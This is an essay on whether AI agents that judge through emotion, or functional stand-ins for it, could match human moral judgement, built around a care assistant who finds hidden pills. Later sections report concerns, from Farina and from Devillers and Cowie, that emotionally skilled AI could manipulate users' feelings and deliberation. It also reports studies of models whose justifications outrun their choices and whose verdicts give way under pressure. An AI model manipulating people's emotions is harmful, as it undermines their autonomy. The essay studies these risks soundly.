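# Whether artificial agents that judge through emotion could make moral judgements as good as human ones

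## The question, its terms and the argument behind it

Many philosophers and psychologists hold that people judge right and wrong largely through their emotions. If they are right, a machine that judged through emotion, or through internal states that do the same job, might make moral judgements much as people do. The idea draws on moral philosophy, where David Hume and Adam Smith gave emotion the leading role in the eighteenth century. It also draws on affective computing, which builds systems to recognise, express, simulate or use emotion. Roddy Cowie, in *Ethical issues in affective computing*, and the philosophers Holger Baumann and Sabine Döring discussed the moral questions in that field. Whether such a machine could judge as well as a person depends on what counts as an emotion and on what makes one moral judgement as good as another.

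### The hidden pills

Suppose a care assistant visits an elderly woman at home every morning. One day the assistant finds two weeks' worth of her heart pills in a sewing box. The woman says she has decided to stop taking them, and asks the assistant to keep quiet because her daughter and her doctor would make a fuss. The assistant, whether a person or a machine, has to judge if keeping quiet would be wrong.

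The choice belongs to the woman with the sewing box, at least if she understands it. Under the international code of ethics for nurses, patients have the right to refuse any treatment, but nurses should also consider whether some impairment has affected the patient's capacity to decide. In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) gave 524 people, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese, a story in which a patient openly refuses medication. The carer was a human in some versions and a robot in others. Participants found it more acceptable for the carer to respect the refusal than to put the patient's health first, though they rated the carer who respected it as less competent and less trustworthy. Unlike that patient, the woman asks for secrecy, which affects the people who rely on the assistant to be honest with them. The study also differs in that participants were judging the carer,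 whereas the idea of a moral machine concerns the carer's own judgement.

### Judging, behaving well and being responsible

A moral judgement is a verdict that something is right, wrong, good, bad, owed or blameworthy. Good behaviour does not require one. *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?* (Kauppinen, 2022) gives the example of worker ants, which instinctively sacrifice themselves for their colony. A locked pill dispenser that reported every missed dose to the doctor might likewise do the right thing for the woman without making a moral judgement.

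AZoRobotics described a small humanoid robot, Nao, that the researchers Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson set up to weigh the risk of a missed dose against the patient's autonomy. If the patient refuses a drug such as a painkiller, the robot backs off. If the patient cannot do without the drug, it may insist or report the refusal to a human overseer. The robot behaves well and does some weighing, but people can reasonably disagree about whether that weighing amounts to a moral judgement.

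Moral agency requires more than moral judgement. Kauppinen uses the term for behaviour that results from the agent's own thought that it is good or required, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds the capacity to bear responsibility. A human carer can judge that she ought to tell the doctor and then, out of cowardice, say nothing. A machine might reach a verdict about the pills even if it would make no sense to blame it if the woman dies. Someone who argues that machines could make moral judgements therefore need not show that they are moral agents.

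Verdicts also come in different kinds. Kauppinen distinguishes judgements that something is good or bad, that an act is right or wrong, that a person deserves praise or blame, and that a character is virtuous or vicious, and suggests that emotion may play a different part in each. The assistant might think it is bad that the woman has stopped taking her pills, that it would be wrong to report her, and that the daughter is to blame for bullying her into secrecy. Anger seems central to blaming the daughter. It is less obvious which emotion, if any, goes with thinking it is bad that the woman stopped her pills.

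### What an emotion is

Affect is the broad class of states with a positive or negative tone, including emotions and moods. An emotion is an affective state directed at something, and it typically has several ingredients. Díaz and Blatter illustrate these with fear in *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, and their list fits the assistant well enough if she is human and the pills frighten her. She sees the woman as in danger, an evaluation that psychologists call an appraisal. She feels uneasy, her heart speeds up, and she has an urge to ring the doctor. She already wanted the woman to stay well before she opened the sewing box, and her fear depends on that concern. Someone without it could notice the same danger and feel no fear.

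Theorists mostly agree that these ingredients occur together in ordinary emotions, but they disagree about which are essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) sorts theories into those that define emotions as feelings, as evaluations or as motivations, and finds problem cases for all of them. The dispute matters for machines because, if feeling is essential, a machine with no experiences has no emotions, whatever else goes on inside it. If evaluation or motivation is essential instead, the requirement is easier to meet. Díaz and Blatter think that evaluative representations are easily within the reach of AI systems, and bodily changes much less so. It therefore helps to distinguish felt emotions, which are consciously experienced, from functional emotions, which are internal states that influence behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not they are felt.

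*Theories of Emotion*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes emotions, which respond to a specific stimulus, from moods, which seem to have no particular object (some philosophers think a mood's object is the whole world). An assistant who slept badly may be short with everyone that morning and may judge the woman more harshly as a result. Anger at the daughter's bullying, however, is about the conduct that the assistant is judging. Kauppinen calls such anger integral to the judgement and the effect of the bad night incidental.

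An emotion can also be fitting or unfitting because it has an object. Fear is fitting when the thing feared is dangerous, so if the pills in the sewing box turn out to be vitamins, the assistant's fear was unfitting. Irritability after a bad night gives her no information about the woman. So a machine with something like moods, which made it harsher on some days and milder on others across all its cases, would not yet have the kind of state that could guide a moral judgement.

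### Three ways to rest on emotion

Sentimentalism is a family of views on which emotions cause moral judgements, constitute them, or are their subject matter. Rationalists hold that moral judgements come from reasoning, and that emotions accompany or result from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) points out that the main sentimentalist claims are logically independent, so "based on emotion" can mean quite different things.

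Emotion may cause the judgement, as when the assistant's fear for the woman leads her to conclude that she must speak up. On this reading, the emotion is a stage in a process, and something else could in principle take its place.

Emotion may be part of moral judgement itself. On this view, thinking that silence is wrong is at least partly disapproving of it, so nobody could make the judgement without disapproving. On a related view, emotion is part of the judgement's content, and to judge that silence is wrong is to judge that guilt would be fitting for whoever keeps silent. A person can think that without feeling guilty, so a machine might need only the concept of guilt to make the judgement.

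Emotion may instead be evidence for the judgement. Fear presents the woman as in danger, roughly as sight presents a door as open, and this gives the assistant some justification for believing that she is. But such evidence can be bad. Kauppinen imagines someone who thinks Jennifer is a bad person, then discovers that the thought came from a disgust he would have felt whatever she was like, so the disgust gave his belief no support.

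A machine's builders would face a different task on each reading. If emotion is a cause of moral judgement, they need a substitute with the same effects. If it is evidence for the judgement, the substitute must also respond reliably to real dangers and real wrongs. If it is part of the judgement, they need emotion itself, and what that requires depends on which ingredients are essential to emotion, which is disputed.

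### The argument

The case for emotional machines as moral judges has four premises:

1. Human moral judgements rest on emotion.
2. An artificial agent can have states that do the work emotion does in those judgements.
3. Such states suffice for genuine moral judgement, whether or not the agent feels them.
4. Judgements formed in this way can be as good as human ones.

If human moral judgements rest on emotion, the argument goes, then an artificial agent that judges through emotion, or through a functional stand-in for it, could judge morally as well as people do. This works only if "rest on" means the same thing throughout the argument. Psychologists might show that emotion causes most human verdicts. But if emotion is part of moral judgement itself, a machine state that merely produces the same verdicts would play emotion's causal role and still leave out part of the judgement.

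If premise 1 is false, there is no emotional work for a machine's states to take over, and the argument fails at its first step. Machines might still judge morally in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Joshua May's argument that reasoning, much of it fast and unconscious, explains most moral judgements. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) gives some support to the idea that machines could reason morally. Leading language models, which are neural networks that learn from text to predict and produce language, wrote marking schemes for moral analyses of cases. These captured 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in schemes that humans had written. The result does not depend on a theory of emotion, but it does not rule out emotion-like states inside the models either. However, Cowie reports Anthony Beavers's view that machines should decide by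 reason alone, and that on a Kantian account their decisions would then not be moral.

If premise 2 fails, people judge through emotion and machines have nothing that serves the same function. A machine would then be like the person in Kauppinen's example who has no sense of humour but can still learn from a book that the boxing match in Chaplin's *City Lights* is funny. A machine could learn in the same way which acts people condemn, and its predictions might be excellent, but it would know only second-hand that those acts are wrong.

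If premise 3 is false, the machine would have inner states that push it towards protecting the woman, but its actions would not rest on any judgement of its own. It could still be useful, as a smoke alarm is. Anyone who thinks that felt disapproval is part of judging will reject this premise, however well the machine performs.

Without premise 4, the machine still makes moral judgements, but poor ones. It might react with alarm to every missed dose, even of vitamins. However, it would not have to be flawless to match people, whose emotions favour their own group and often conflict with each other. Kauppinen concludes that feelings need training or regulation before they are a desirable guide.

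### What "as good" could mean

The simplest approach is to compare verdicts alone, by checking whether the assistant reaches the conclusion about the pills that a good human judge would. This is easy to test where people agree, but they may disagree about the sewing box. A judge can also reach a good verdict by luck or from memory. May and researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere therefore distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. According to a university news service's report on their *Nature* paper, language models have in effect memorised the existing test questions and the commentary on the answers (UAB Reporter, 2026).

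A stricter standard is whether the judge's verdict depends on the relevant details of the case. The verdict should probably change if the heart pills become vitamins, but it should not change if Monday becomes Tuesday. May and his co-authors want tests that vary both relevant and irrelevant details, partly because researchers have seen models give opposite answers to the same question when only the answer format changed. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides the skill into five abilities: noticing the morally relevant features, weighting them, connecting them to moral reasons, combining them into a coherent judgement and recognising when information is missing. The last ability is especially important for the assistant, who does not yet know whether the woman understands the risk she is running.

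*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects that tests of this sort treat human answers as the truth, which works poorly where people hold different values. It proposes structural conditions in place of a human baseline. Under such conditions, it seems a machine could be competent and still disagree with most people about the pills.

Under the most demanding standard, the assistant should understand why silence would be wrong, if it is, and hold to that verdict when someone presses it to change its mind. A moral conviction is an attitude that someone holds as a matter of right and wrong and is ready to act on and maintain under pressure. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a classification of what language models can do, lists moral judgement separately from standing by the judgement under stress and from carrying it out despite opposition. A judge can have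 one of these abilities without another. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 language models and found that some of them gave justifications from the top of a scale of moral development for choices that belonged near the bottom. Such an assistant might explain very well why the woman's secret is hers to keep, then reveal it the first time the daughter asked sharply. Human carers do this too, sometimes because they are afraid of the daughter, so emotion can weaken a commitment as well as support it.

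## What Cowie, Baumann and Döring wrote about emotional machines

The four-premise argument combines ideas that Cowie, Baumann and Döring mostly discussed for other purposes. Cowie, a psychologist, was explaining ethics to engineers. Baumann and Döring, both philosophers, worried about what machines that detect emotion might do to their users. All three contributed to *Emotion-Oriented Systems*, edited by Cowie, Pelachaud and Petta (2011), the handbook of a research network on emotion and computing called HUMAINE. Their work can support a case for machines as moral judges, but only with extra steps that they did not take.

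### Why the gut matters

Cowie calls a moral judgement "ethical" if it has some grounding in reason and is not just a gut feeling. He adds that "the gut matters in ethics", and gives historical reasons. For Hume and Smith, doing wrong ultimately meant producing situations that offend people's moral sentiments. Cowie thinks that Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill developed the same idea into utilitarianism, the principle that our basic duty is to bring the greatest happiness to the greatest number. This groups the four rather loosely, because Hume and Smith were explaining how people come to disapprove of things, whereas Bentham and Mill were saying what people should try to increase. A utilitarian machine could add up the feelings of everyone affected by a decision without having any feelings itself.

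Cowie concludes only that these arguments, whether or not they succeed, reflect what he thinks is a deep intuition that emotion is at the core of what makes us moral beings, so nobody should be surprised that affective computing raises ethical questions. This does not amount to endorsing the claim that human moral judgements rest on emotion. He also presents two rival traditions. Immanuel Kant's bases morality on principles that all rational agents could follow, and Thomas Hobbes's treats moral codes as contracts that hold a society together. He doubts that argument can settle the dispute, because a starting point that one side finds self-evident seems opaque to the other. For practical purposes, he points engineers to short lists of principles that people from different traditions can accept, such as respecting autonomy and avoiding harm.

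### Emotions that contain a verdict

Cowie comes closer to the idea of an emotional moral judge when he says that some emotions, such as righteous anger and remorse, seem to include a moral judgement. If the assistant is righteously angry with the daughter for bullying her mother, she already thinks the daughter has done wrong, and if she feels remorse about keeping the secret, she thinks she has done wrong herself. Cowie also mentions research that links morality to disgust, which seems at first to be purely biological. He concludes that if these connections are real, it is misguided to model emotion apart from morality.

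An engineer who wanted a machine to have righteous anger would have to give it the ability to think that somebody had done wrong. It does not follow that a machine with emotions would gain moral judgement without further work. The point may even count against using emotion as a shortcut, because if the anger contains the judgement, the machine must be able to judge before it can be angry. A defender of emotional machines could reply that the machine would gain both at once, because disapproving of the daughter's conduct and judging it wrong are the same thing. The engineer would then have one problem instead of two, but it would be no easier to solve.

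The most radical proposal Cowie reports is the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's view that empathy, which is primarily affective, lies at the root of moral behaviour towards others. Cowie says it "does not follow automatically" that machines without human-like emotions will treat people badly, though he thinks the idea is worth pondering. However, his point is about behaviour, and a machine such as a locked pill dispenser can behave well without judging anything.

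Cowie also doubts that machines are entitled to judge. Everyday words for emotions are rarely morally neutral. To say that someone is sulking is to criticise them, and he doubts that people would grant a machine the right to do that. A machine can also cause trouble by leaving out the moral question. If it records that a person is angry but not why, nobody can tell from the record whether the anger is justified, which is the key moral question about anger. Cowie thinks people would probably assume that it was not. If a monitoring system logged the woman with the sewing box as "agitated" just after her daughter had shouted at her, a doctor might read the entry as a symptom. The entry would then have helped the doctor to judge her unfairly, even though the system had made no judgement itself.

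Cowie thinks people should recognise that they are not entitled to pass some judgements, even privately, and that machines are probably under the same restriction, if they have any business judging morally at all. But a machine might reach verdicts as good as a person's without having the standing to announce them, just as a stranger on a bus may see correctly that one partner is to blame for a couple's quarrel and still have no business saying so. The doubt about entitlement also seems weaker when someone has asked for the verdict, as when the woman asks the assistant whether she is being unfair to her daughter.

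Whether a machine could do what emotion does for humans depends partly on how complicated emotion is. Cowie describes one model in which an emotion is a set of numbers that rise under certain conditions and then decay over time, and a website that credited the robot dog Aibo with "real emotions and instincts". But a good deal of research, including his own, suggests that emotional processes are far more impressive than people usually recognise. He connects this with an ancient dispute between the Stoics, who wanted to subordinate emotion completely to intellect, and Augustine, who replied that people whom no emotion ever stirs lose "every shred of humanity". A machine with no emotions might be missing little of value if the Stoics were right. But if Augustine was right and emotion is as sophisticated as Cowie suspects, a decaying number labelled "anger" is unlikely to be an adequate substitute.

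Cowie warns that when people see a machine show some signs of an emotion, they tend to assume that it has the rest of what goes with that emotion in a human. If a robot looks worried about the missed pills, people may assume that it will also keep thinking about the woman, notice if she gets worse and call for help, when it may do none of those things. Cowie cites the philosopher Aaron Sloman's advice to analyse fully what an ability involves before claiming that a machine has it, which seems sensible for moral judgement too.

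### Beavers, Guarini and inner conflict

Cowie also reports a disagreement about whether machines should have emotions. Beavers, the philosopher who wanted machines to decide by reason alone, held in a 2009 paper that the tension between reason and emotion is a human phenomenon that designers should not build into machines. Cowie adds that on Beavers's "Kantian view" purely rational decisions would not be moral at all.

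For Kant, duty involves the possibility of doing otherwise. The moral law is an "ought" for people because they are also capable of ignoring it. Kant based morality on reason, so a purely rational machine looks like his ideal, but "ought" would not apply to a machine that could only do the right thing.

In a related paper, *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?*, Beavers uses this account of morality against Kant, although Cowie's phrase might suggest that he accepted it. He argues that engineers could build a genuinely moral robot only by making it capable of behaving immorally. Nobody could morally want that, so we should want robots that merely simulate moral behaviour. Beavers then asks why we should want anything different from human beings. He regards this as close to a reductio of Kant's ethics (an argument that shows a view to be absurd by following it through). He blames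 Kant's underlying religious assumption that humans are fallen creatures.

This argument has a weak point. We might accept the risk of immoral behaviour in people because they already exist and their freedom matters to them, yet refuse to create new beings that carry the same risk. Preferring simulated morality in robots would then give us little reason to want it for humans. Beavers himself later worried about where this line of thought might lead. According to White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, Beavers warned in 2012 of an "ethical nihilism" in which ideas like conscience and duty disappear and only each agent's place in a chain of causes remains. He proposed rearranging traditional moral concepts to avoid it.

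Marcello Guarini replied to Beavers the same year in *Conative Dimensions of Machine Ethics* (2012). He describes Beavers as holding that machine ethics can drop the idea of duty as a kind of internal conflict. Guarini argues for keeping some aspects of duty, though he does not defend the details of Kant's position. Cowie summarises his reply as a practical argument that conflicts like those humans experience will probably arise in machines whatever their designers intend, so artificial emotion and artificial ethics need to be developed together.

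An artificial care assistant might have the goals of keeping the woman healthy, respecting her wishes and being honest with her doctor. When it finds the pills, these goals conflict. The assistant could face this conflict without having emotions. A program that plans hospital rotas also has to trade off competing goals, and nobody thinks it has emotions. "Conative" in Guarini's title means related to wanting and striving, which covers more than emotion. If Guarini is right that machines will face conflicts, they need some way of handling them, but it would take further argument to show that the way must be emotional.

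Beavers later gave emotion a much larger role. In *On the Moral Implications and Restrictions Surrounding Affective Computing*, Beavers and Slattery (2017) argue that machines need simulated affects to make moral decisions. They also think affects are needed to resolve ambiguities in what people and machines say. This may be a reversal of the view that machines should decide by reason alone, or Beavers may have been using "moral" in different ways. In 2009 he was asking whether a machine's decisions would count as moral by Kant's standard. In 2017 he and Slattery may have meant only that machines need simulated affect to make acceptable decisions about moral matters. That would fit his earlier preference for robots that simulate morality, since Beavers and Slattery state that the machines do not have the affective states they display.

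Of all these texts, Beavers and Slattery's comes closest to the case for emotional machines as moral judges, but it leaves a gap. They claim that a machine needs simulated affect to make moral decisions, whereas the third premise of the argument is that states that play the role of emotion are enough for genuine moral judgement. Simulated affect could be necessary without being enough. Beavers and Slattery also acknowledge that it involves a fundamental deception, because people will find it hard to keep in mind that the machine does not have the feelings it shows. They do not think that all deception is bad, but they accept that this kind could lead to abuse.

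### How many things a machine can do

After reviewing these debates, Cowie sets them aside as "speculation, not practice". The machines people could build when he was writing, in about 2013, had "very few courses of action to choose between" by human standards. As long as builders make systems that do only a few things, and specify when they should do each, he thinks the builders are responsible and that holding the systems ethically responsible only confuses the issue.

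Here he agrees with a set of principles for robotics from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK research funder. The principles treat robots as products and require that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. But Cowie does not accept everything in them. They seem to require people to regard robots as tools however closely the robots' intelligence and emotions come to resemble ours, and he remarks that to many people this seems the opposite of ethical. His view about responsibility could therefore change as machines become more capable.

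The Andersons' robot, Nao, fits Cowie's description well. When a patient refuses medication, it can do little more than back off, insist or report the refusal. The description does not fit the AI agents of 2026, which are language models that can plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. An agent with access to the woman's phone and medical records could ask her why she stopped taking the pills, look up the risks, offer to arrange a private talk with a pharmacist, write to the doctor in vague or blunt terms, or keep the secret. Its developers need not have listed these options or specified when to choose them. Cowie's premise was reasonable for the systems he knew, but it is now false of some widely used ones.

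So the moral questions Cowie called speculative have become practical. He held builders responsible because they decide what their machines do in each situation. That reason no longer applies to agents like these, but there are other reasons to hold builders responsible. A company that releases an agent whose choices it cannot predict has decided to take a risk with other people's interests, like someone who lets an untrained dog off the lead in a playground. We blame the owner even though the owner did not choose whom the dog would bite.

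Having many options also does not make a choice a moral judgement. A chess program chooses among a huge number of possible lines of play without judging any of them right or wrong. Whether the agent makes a moral judgement depends on how it chooses, and in particular on whether it keeps the secret because of something like a view about what it owes the woman. Cowie's remark about courses of action does not help with that question.

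### Protecting the user's autonomy

Baumann and Döring's chapter, *Emotion-oriented systems and the autonomy of persons* (2011), is about the risk that machines that deal with emotion will interfere with people's control over their own lives. As Cowie explains it, their argument depends on the idea of procedural independence. People have the potential to be autonomous, but they can exercise it only if they are free from influences that undermine their ability to reflect on themselves and decide rationally. Deception is one such influence, because it gives people a false impression of their options.

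Information about a person's emotions can also threaten procedural independence. Once others have it, it can restrict her options in ways she would not choose. Suppose a machine tells the daughter that her mother becomes frightened whenever anyone mentions hospital. The daughter could win any argument about the pills by bringing up hospital, without anyone telling her mother anything false.

Baumann and Döring propose two duties. People should respect one another's control over who can access information about their emotional states, and anyone who obtains such information has a special responsibility not to misuse it or exploit the person's vulnerabilities. From these duties they derive the rule that emotion-oriented systems should take no action that users, "as autonomous persons", "do not or cannot endorse". They mainly mean uses of information about the user's emotions. They say developers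 have a prima facie duty (one that holds unless something more important outweighs it) to build machines that cannot infringe people's autonomy under normal conditions.

The woman would not endorse the machine telling her daughter what she is afraid of, so the rule fairly clearly forbids it. The rule is less clear about the pills. Telling the doctor about missed doses does not reveal an emotion, so it may fall outside the rule's main concern. If the rule does apply, a lot depends on the words "as autonomous persons". The woman plainly does not endorse a call to the doctor. But if she is confused and thinks she has already taken the pills, her refusal may not be autonomous, and it is hard to say what the rule then requires. Read literally, "do not or cannot" would also forbid helpful actions that the user has never thought about but would welcome.

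A machine could follow a simple version of the rule without making any moral judgement, for example if its developers blocked it from sharing data about emotions with anyone but the user. In harder cases, it would need to work out what the woman could endorse if she were thinking clearly, which begins to look like moral judgement. This is an inference from the rule. Cowie does not say that Baumann and Döring hold any view on whether machines could make moral judgements, or whether emotion would make those judgements as good as human ones. Döring's theory that emotions are perceptions of value is more relevant to that question, but it is about human emotion.

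Lydia Farina has since connected a similar worry with human moral judgement in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*. Farina supposes that AI systems will become able to recognise people's emotions accurately and predict what they will do as a result. Such systems could then manipulate people by inducing or regulating their emotions. Since emotion influences how people deliberate, this would interfere with their deliberation, and it would be difficult to call the resulting actions autonomous. Farina follows the philosopher Michael Klenk in holding that manipulation can result from carelessness as well as intent.

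How serious this is depends on the role of emotion in moral judgement. Farina argues that if emotions constitute moral judgements and reasons only justify them afterwards, whoever can induce an emotion in a person can control that person's moral deliberation. If emotions only draw people's attention to what they value, the influence is less direct, though Farina thinks it is still a threat. So the first premise of the argument for emotional machines has the awkward consequence that the more human moral judgement depends on emotion, the easier it is for a machine that is good with emotions to distort the judgements of the people around it. For example, an assistant skilled at soothing the daughter might leave her less able to notice that something was wrong.

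Cowie's own emphasis seems to have moved in this direction. In *The Good Our Field Can Hope to Do*, Cowie (2012) set out to discuss the technology "as it is, rather than as it might be imagined". He found a high proportion of its applications ethically neutral, and thought that uses in entertainment did no great harm or good. He hoped, among other benefits, that machines would help humans make judgements about emotion, which leaves the judging to the humans. In *Ethical Considerations on Affective Computing*, Devillers and Cowie (2023) still saw large benefits, including tutoring, treatment for emotional disorders and relief from isolation. But they warned that emotionally engaging systems can become addictive and manipulative, and that such systems give dangerous power to whoever controls them.

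Devillers and Cowie also expected machines to act on impoverished representations of what people feel, especially people from certain groups. This is a problem for any machine meant to judge through emotion. If it mistakes the woman's fear of her daughter for confusion, its response to her will be unfitting however well the rest of the system works. These concerns are all about what the technology does to people and who controls it, and they don't add a new position on whether machines can judge morally.

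### Judging emotion by means of emotion

In another chapter of the HUMAINE handbook, the philosopher Peter Goldie joins Döring and Cowie in arguing that nobody has a sound conceptual framework for understanding emotion, and that this makes emotional technology unlike most others. Everyone knows what a mobile phone is, even though its risks may be hard to measure. But philosophers and scientists disagree about whether something made of metal and carbon fibre could have an emotion, and about whether a thing must be able to feel fear to be afraid.

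They explain the second disagreement with a distinction from the philosopher Ned Block. Access consciousness is roughly the kind involved in storing and processing information. A machine could have it if it recognised a threat, took evasive action and perhaps also registered that it was in a threatened state. Phenomenal consciousness requires that there is something it is like to be in the state. A machine with only access consciousness might have a functional emotion but not a felt one. Goldie, Döring and Cowie say we have no idea whether it is even conceptually possible for machines to have felt emotions, so two of the writers who inspired the argument for emotional machines left one of its main questions open.

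Cowie, Baumann and Döring were much more confident about human judgement. They wrote that philosophers and psychologists have replaced the old picture of dispassionate ethical judgement with one in which emotions are central. This makes emotional machines difficult to evaluate, because people would be relying partly on their own emotions to judge artificial ones.

The difficulty would affect any attempt to compare human and machine judges. Someone who finds a robot's face eerie may think less of its verdict about the pills than of the same verdict from a nurse, while someone who finds the robot charming may make the opposite mistake. Researchers can partly deal with this by hiding who produced each verdict. But people would still have feelings about the case itself, such as pity for the woman or anger at her daughter, and those may affect which verdict they think is better. How far this undermines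 the comparison depends on how much of human moral judgement comes from emotion. On this question, Goldie, Döring and Cowie rely on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose conclusions rationalists such as May reject.

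## Whether human moral judgement depends on emotion

Goldie, Döring and Cowie adopted Haidt's view that emotions are central to moral judgement, which is the first premise of the argument for emotional machines. "Central" could mean several things. Emotions might influence moral judgements, as tiredness does. They might be sufficient, so that anyone with the right feeling thereby makes a judgement. They might be necessary, so that a person who could not feel could not judge. Or they might be part of the judgement itself. Psychologists have tested the claim about influence much more thoroughly than the others, and later research has not supported some of the best-known results in its favour.

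### The main positions

Hume wrote that an action or character is vicious because "its view causes a pleasure or uneasiness of a particular kind". As Kauppinen explains, Hume compared moral qualities with colours. A canary is yellow because it looks yellow to people with normal eyesight in daylight. Similarly, on one reading of Hume, an act is wrong because it would displease people who knew the facts and had set their own interests aside. Smith gave much the same role to an imagined "impartial spectator". So both philosophers thought that only some feelings bear on whether an act is wrong. If the daughter is cross about the missed pills because she will have to cancel a holiday, her crossness does not make her mother's conduct wrong.

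According to Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, eighteenth-century rationalists and sentimentalists such as Hume and Smith agreed that reason helps people reach moral judgements and that feelings accompany them. They disagreed about what the judgement itself is. The rationalists thought it was an ordinary belief, while the sentimentalists thought it was a feeling or something like one.

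The philosopher Jesse Prinz defends a simple version of the sentimentalist answer, in which judging that something is wrong is having a negative feeling towards it. He argues that emotions are necessary and sufficient for moral judgement, and that the best explanation is that moral judgements consist of emotions. The philosopher Hanno Sauer gives a similar argument but counts only emotional responses that the person could endorse on reflection.

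Haidt holds that most moral judgements come from fast, automatic intuitions that include at least a trace of feeling. In his view, people usually reason afterwards, mainly to justify their judgement to others. He allows that a few people, such as philosophers, sometimes reason their way to a moral view in private.

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, thinks two processes compete in moral judgement. He relies on two imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it permissible to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most think it impermissible to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this also kills one person and saves five. Greene thinks the thought of pushing someone sets off an alarm-like emotional reaction, whereas people who approve of pushing have weighed the harms and benefits.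 In his view the weighing also depends on emotion, because a milder kind of affect makes people care about those harms and benefits.

According to neo-sentimentalism, to judge an act wrong is to judge that guilt or anger would be a fitting response to it, whether or not the judge feels either. Eggers thinks this view belongs with rationalism because it treats the judgement as a belief, even though the belief is about emotions. Neo-sentimentalism could therefore be true even if emotions never caused any moral judgements.

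Rationalists such as May argue for unconscious reasoning on the grounds that people's verdicts respond to fine differences in what someone intended and what resulted. The philosophers and psychologists Bryce Huebner, Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser similarly suggested in 2009 that the mind quickly works out who did what to whom, and whether they meant to, and then applies moral principles the person may be unaware of. On their account, emotion might follow the verdict and motivate the person to act. May concedes that verdicts can match a principle without resulting from reasoning with it, just as a thrown ball follows the laws of mechanics without any reasoning.

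### Disgust and harsher verdicts

Disgust is more useful than anger for testing whether feelings influence moral verdicts. People are usually angry about something they already think is wrong, but a blocked drain can disgust them without anyone having done wrong. If that disgust makes them condemn a shoplifter more harshly, the feeling must be responsible. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) give this as the reason psychologists concentrated on disgust.

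Early experiments suggested that disgust makes moral judgements harsher. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, "take" for some and "often" for others. The participants then rated misdeeds as more immoral when the description contained their word. In 2008, Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues had people make moral judgements near a foul-smelling spray, at a filthy desk, after writing about a disgusting experience, or after watching a revolting toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*. The smell made judgements harsher in general, but the other three methods did so only among people who pay a lot of attention to their bodily sensations.

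In 2011, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Prinz reported the most dramatic result. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water, and asked them to rate the wrongness of acts such as shoplifting, taking bribes and eating one's dead dog. The people who had the bitter drink judged the acts much more harshly. Psychologists often express such differences as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The bitter drink's effect was 1.09 compared with water and 1.22 compared with punch.

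*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) combined eleven attempts to repeat this experiment, with 1,137 participants. People rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, so it worked as intended. But on a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of wrongness was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet punch. One of the analyses found a reliable difference between the bitter drink and water, but disgust cannot explain why the punch had the same effect.

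Other attempts at replication also failed. In two experiments with about 40 people each, Schnall had found that people judged more leniently when they felt clean, with effects of 0.60 and 0.85. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated both experiments in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* (2014), with 208 and 126 people, and found effects of almost zero. In *Clean Data*, Schnall replied that their result was a statistical artefact and cited two independent replications of the first experiment, which had found effects of 0.47 and 0.48. Johnson and a larger group of colleagues then tested disgust itself on 1,412 participants in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* (2016). They found no direct effect, and no sign of one in people who were especially sensitive to their bodily states.

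Individual failures might be bad luck, so the pooled results are more informative. Landy and Goodwin gathered 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, in which researchers induced disgust unrelated to the case people were judging. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, so disgust accounted for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's verdicts. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that journals were more willing to print positive results. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this statistically, the average effect fell to −0.01.

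They also thought that even 0.11 was probably too high. Someone who watches the man in *Trainspotting* may disapprove of him as well as feel disgusted, and someone seated at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter. Participants would then start the task already disapproving, and researchers would mistake the effect of that disapproval for an effect of disgust.

The newest meta-analysis is more favourable to the sentimentalists. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) pooled 101 studies with 18,180 participants and found an effect of 0.40, on a scale very close to *d*. But 40 of the studies measured how easily people are disgusted in general, and many of the outcomes were attitudes, for example to politics or homosexuality, rather than verdicts on acts. Across the 61 studies of temporary disgust, the effect was 0.30. Dirty or polluted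 surroundings had an effect of only 0.05, and cleanliness had none.

Salvo and colleagues found little sign of publication bias, but they included only published work. They also included Eskine's original experiment but not its eleven replications or the 2016 experiments with 1,412 people. Results varied so much from study to study that an average is hard to interpret. Landy and Goodwin's estimate therefore looks more trustworthy, although it is older. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, from 2024, reviews the conflicting results and treats it as unclear whether the effect can be replicated or is specific to disgust. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge various offences with a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. The people with a hand in ice water were the harshest, which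 is some reason to doubt that the effect is specific to disgust.

### Feelings about the case itself

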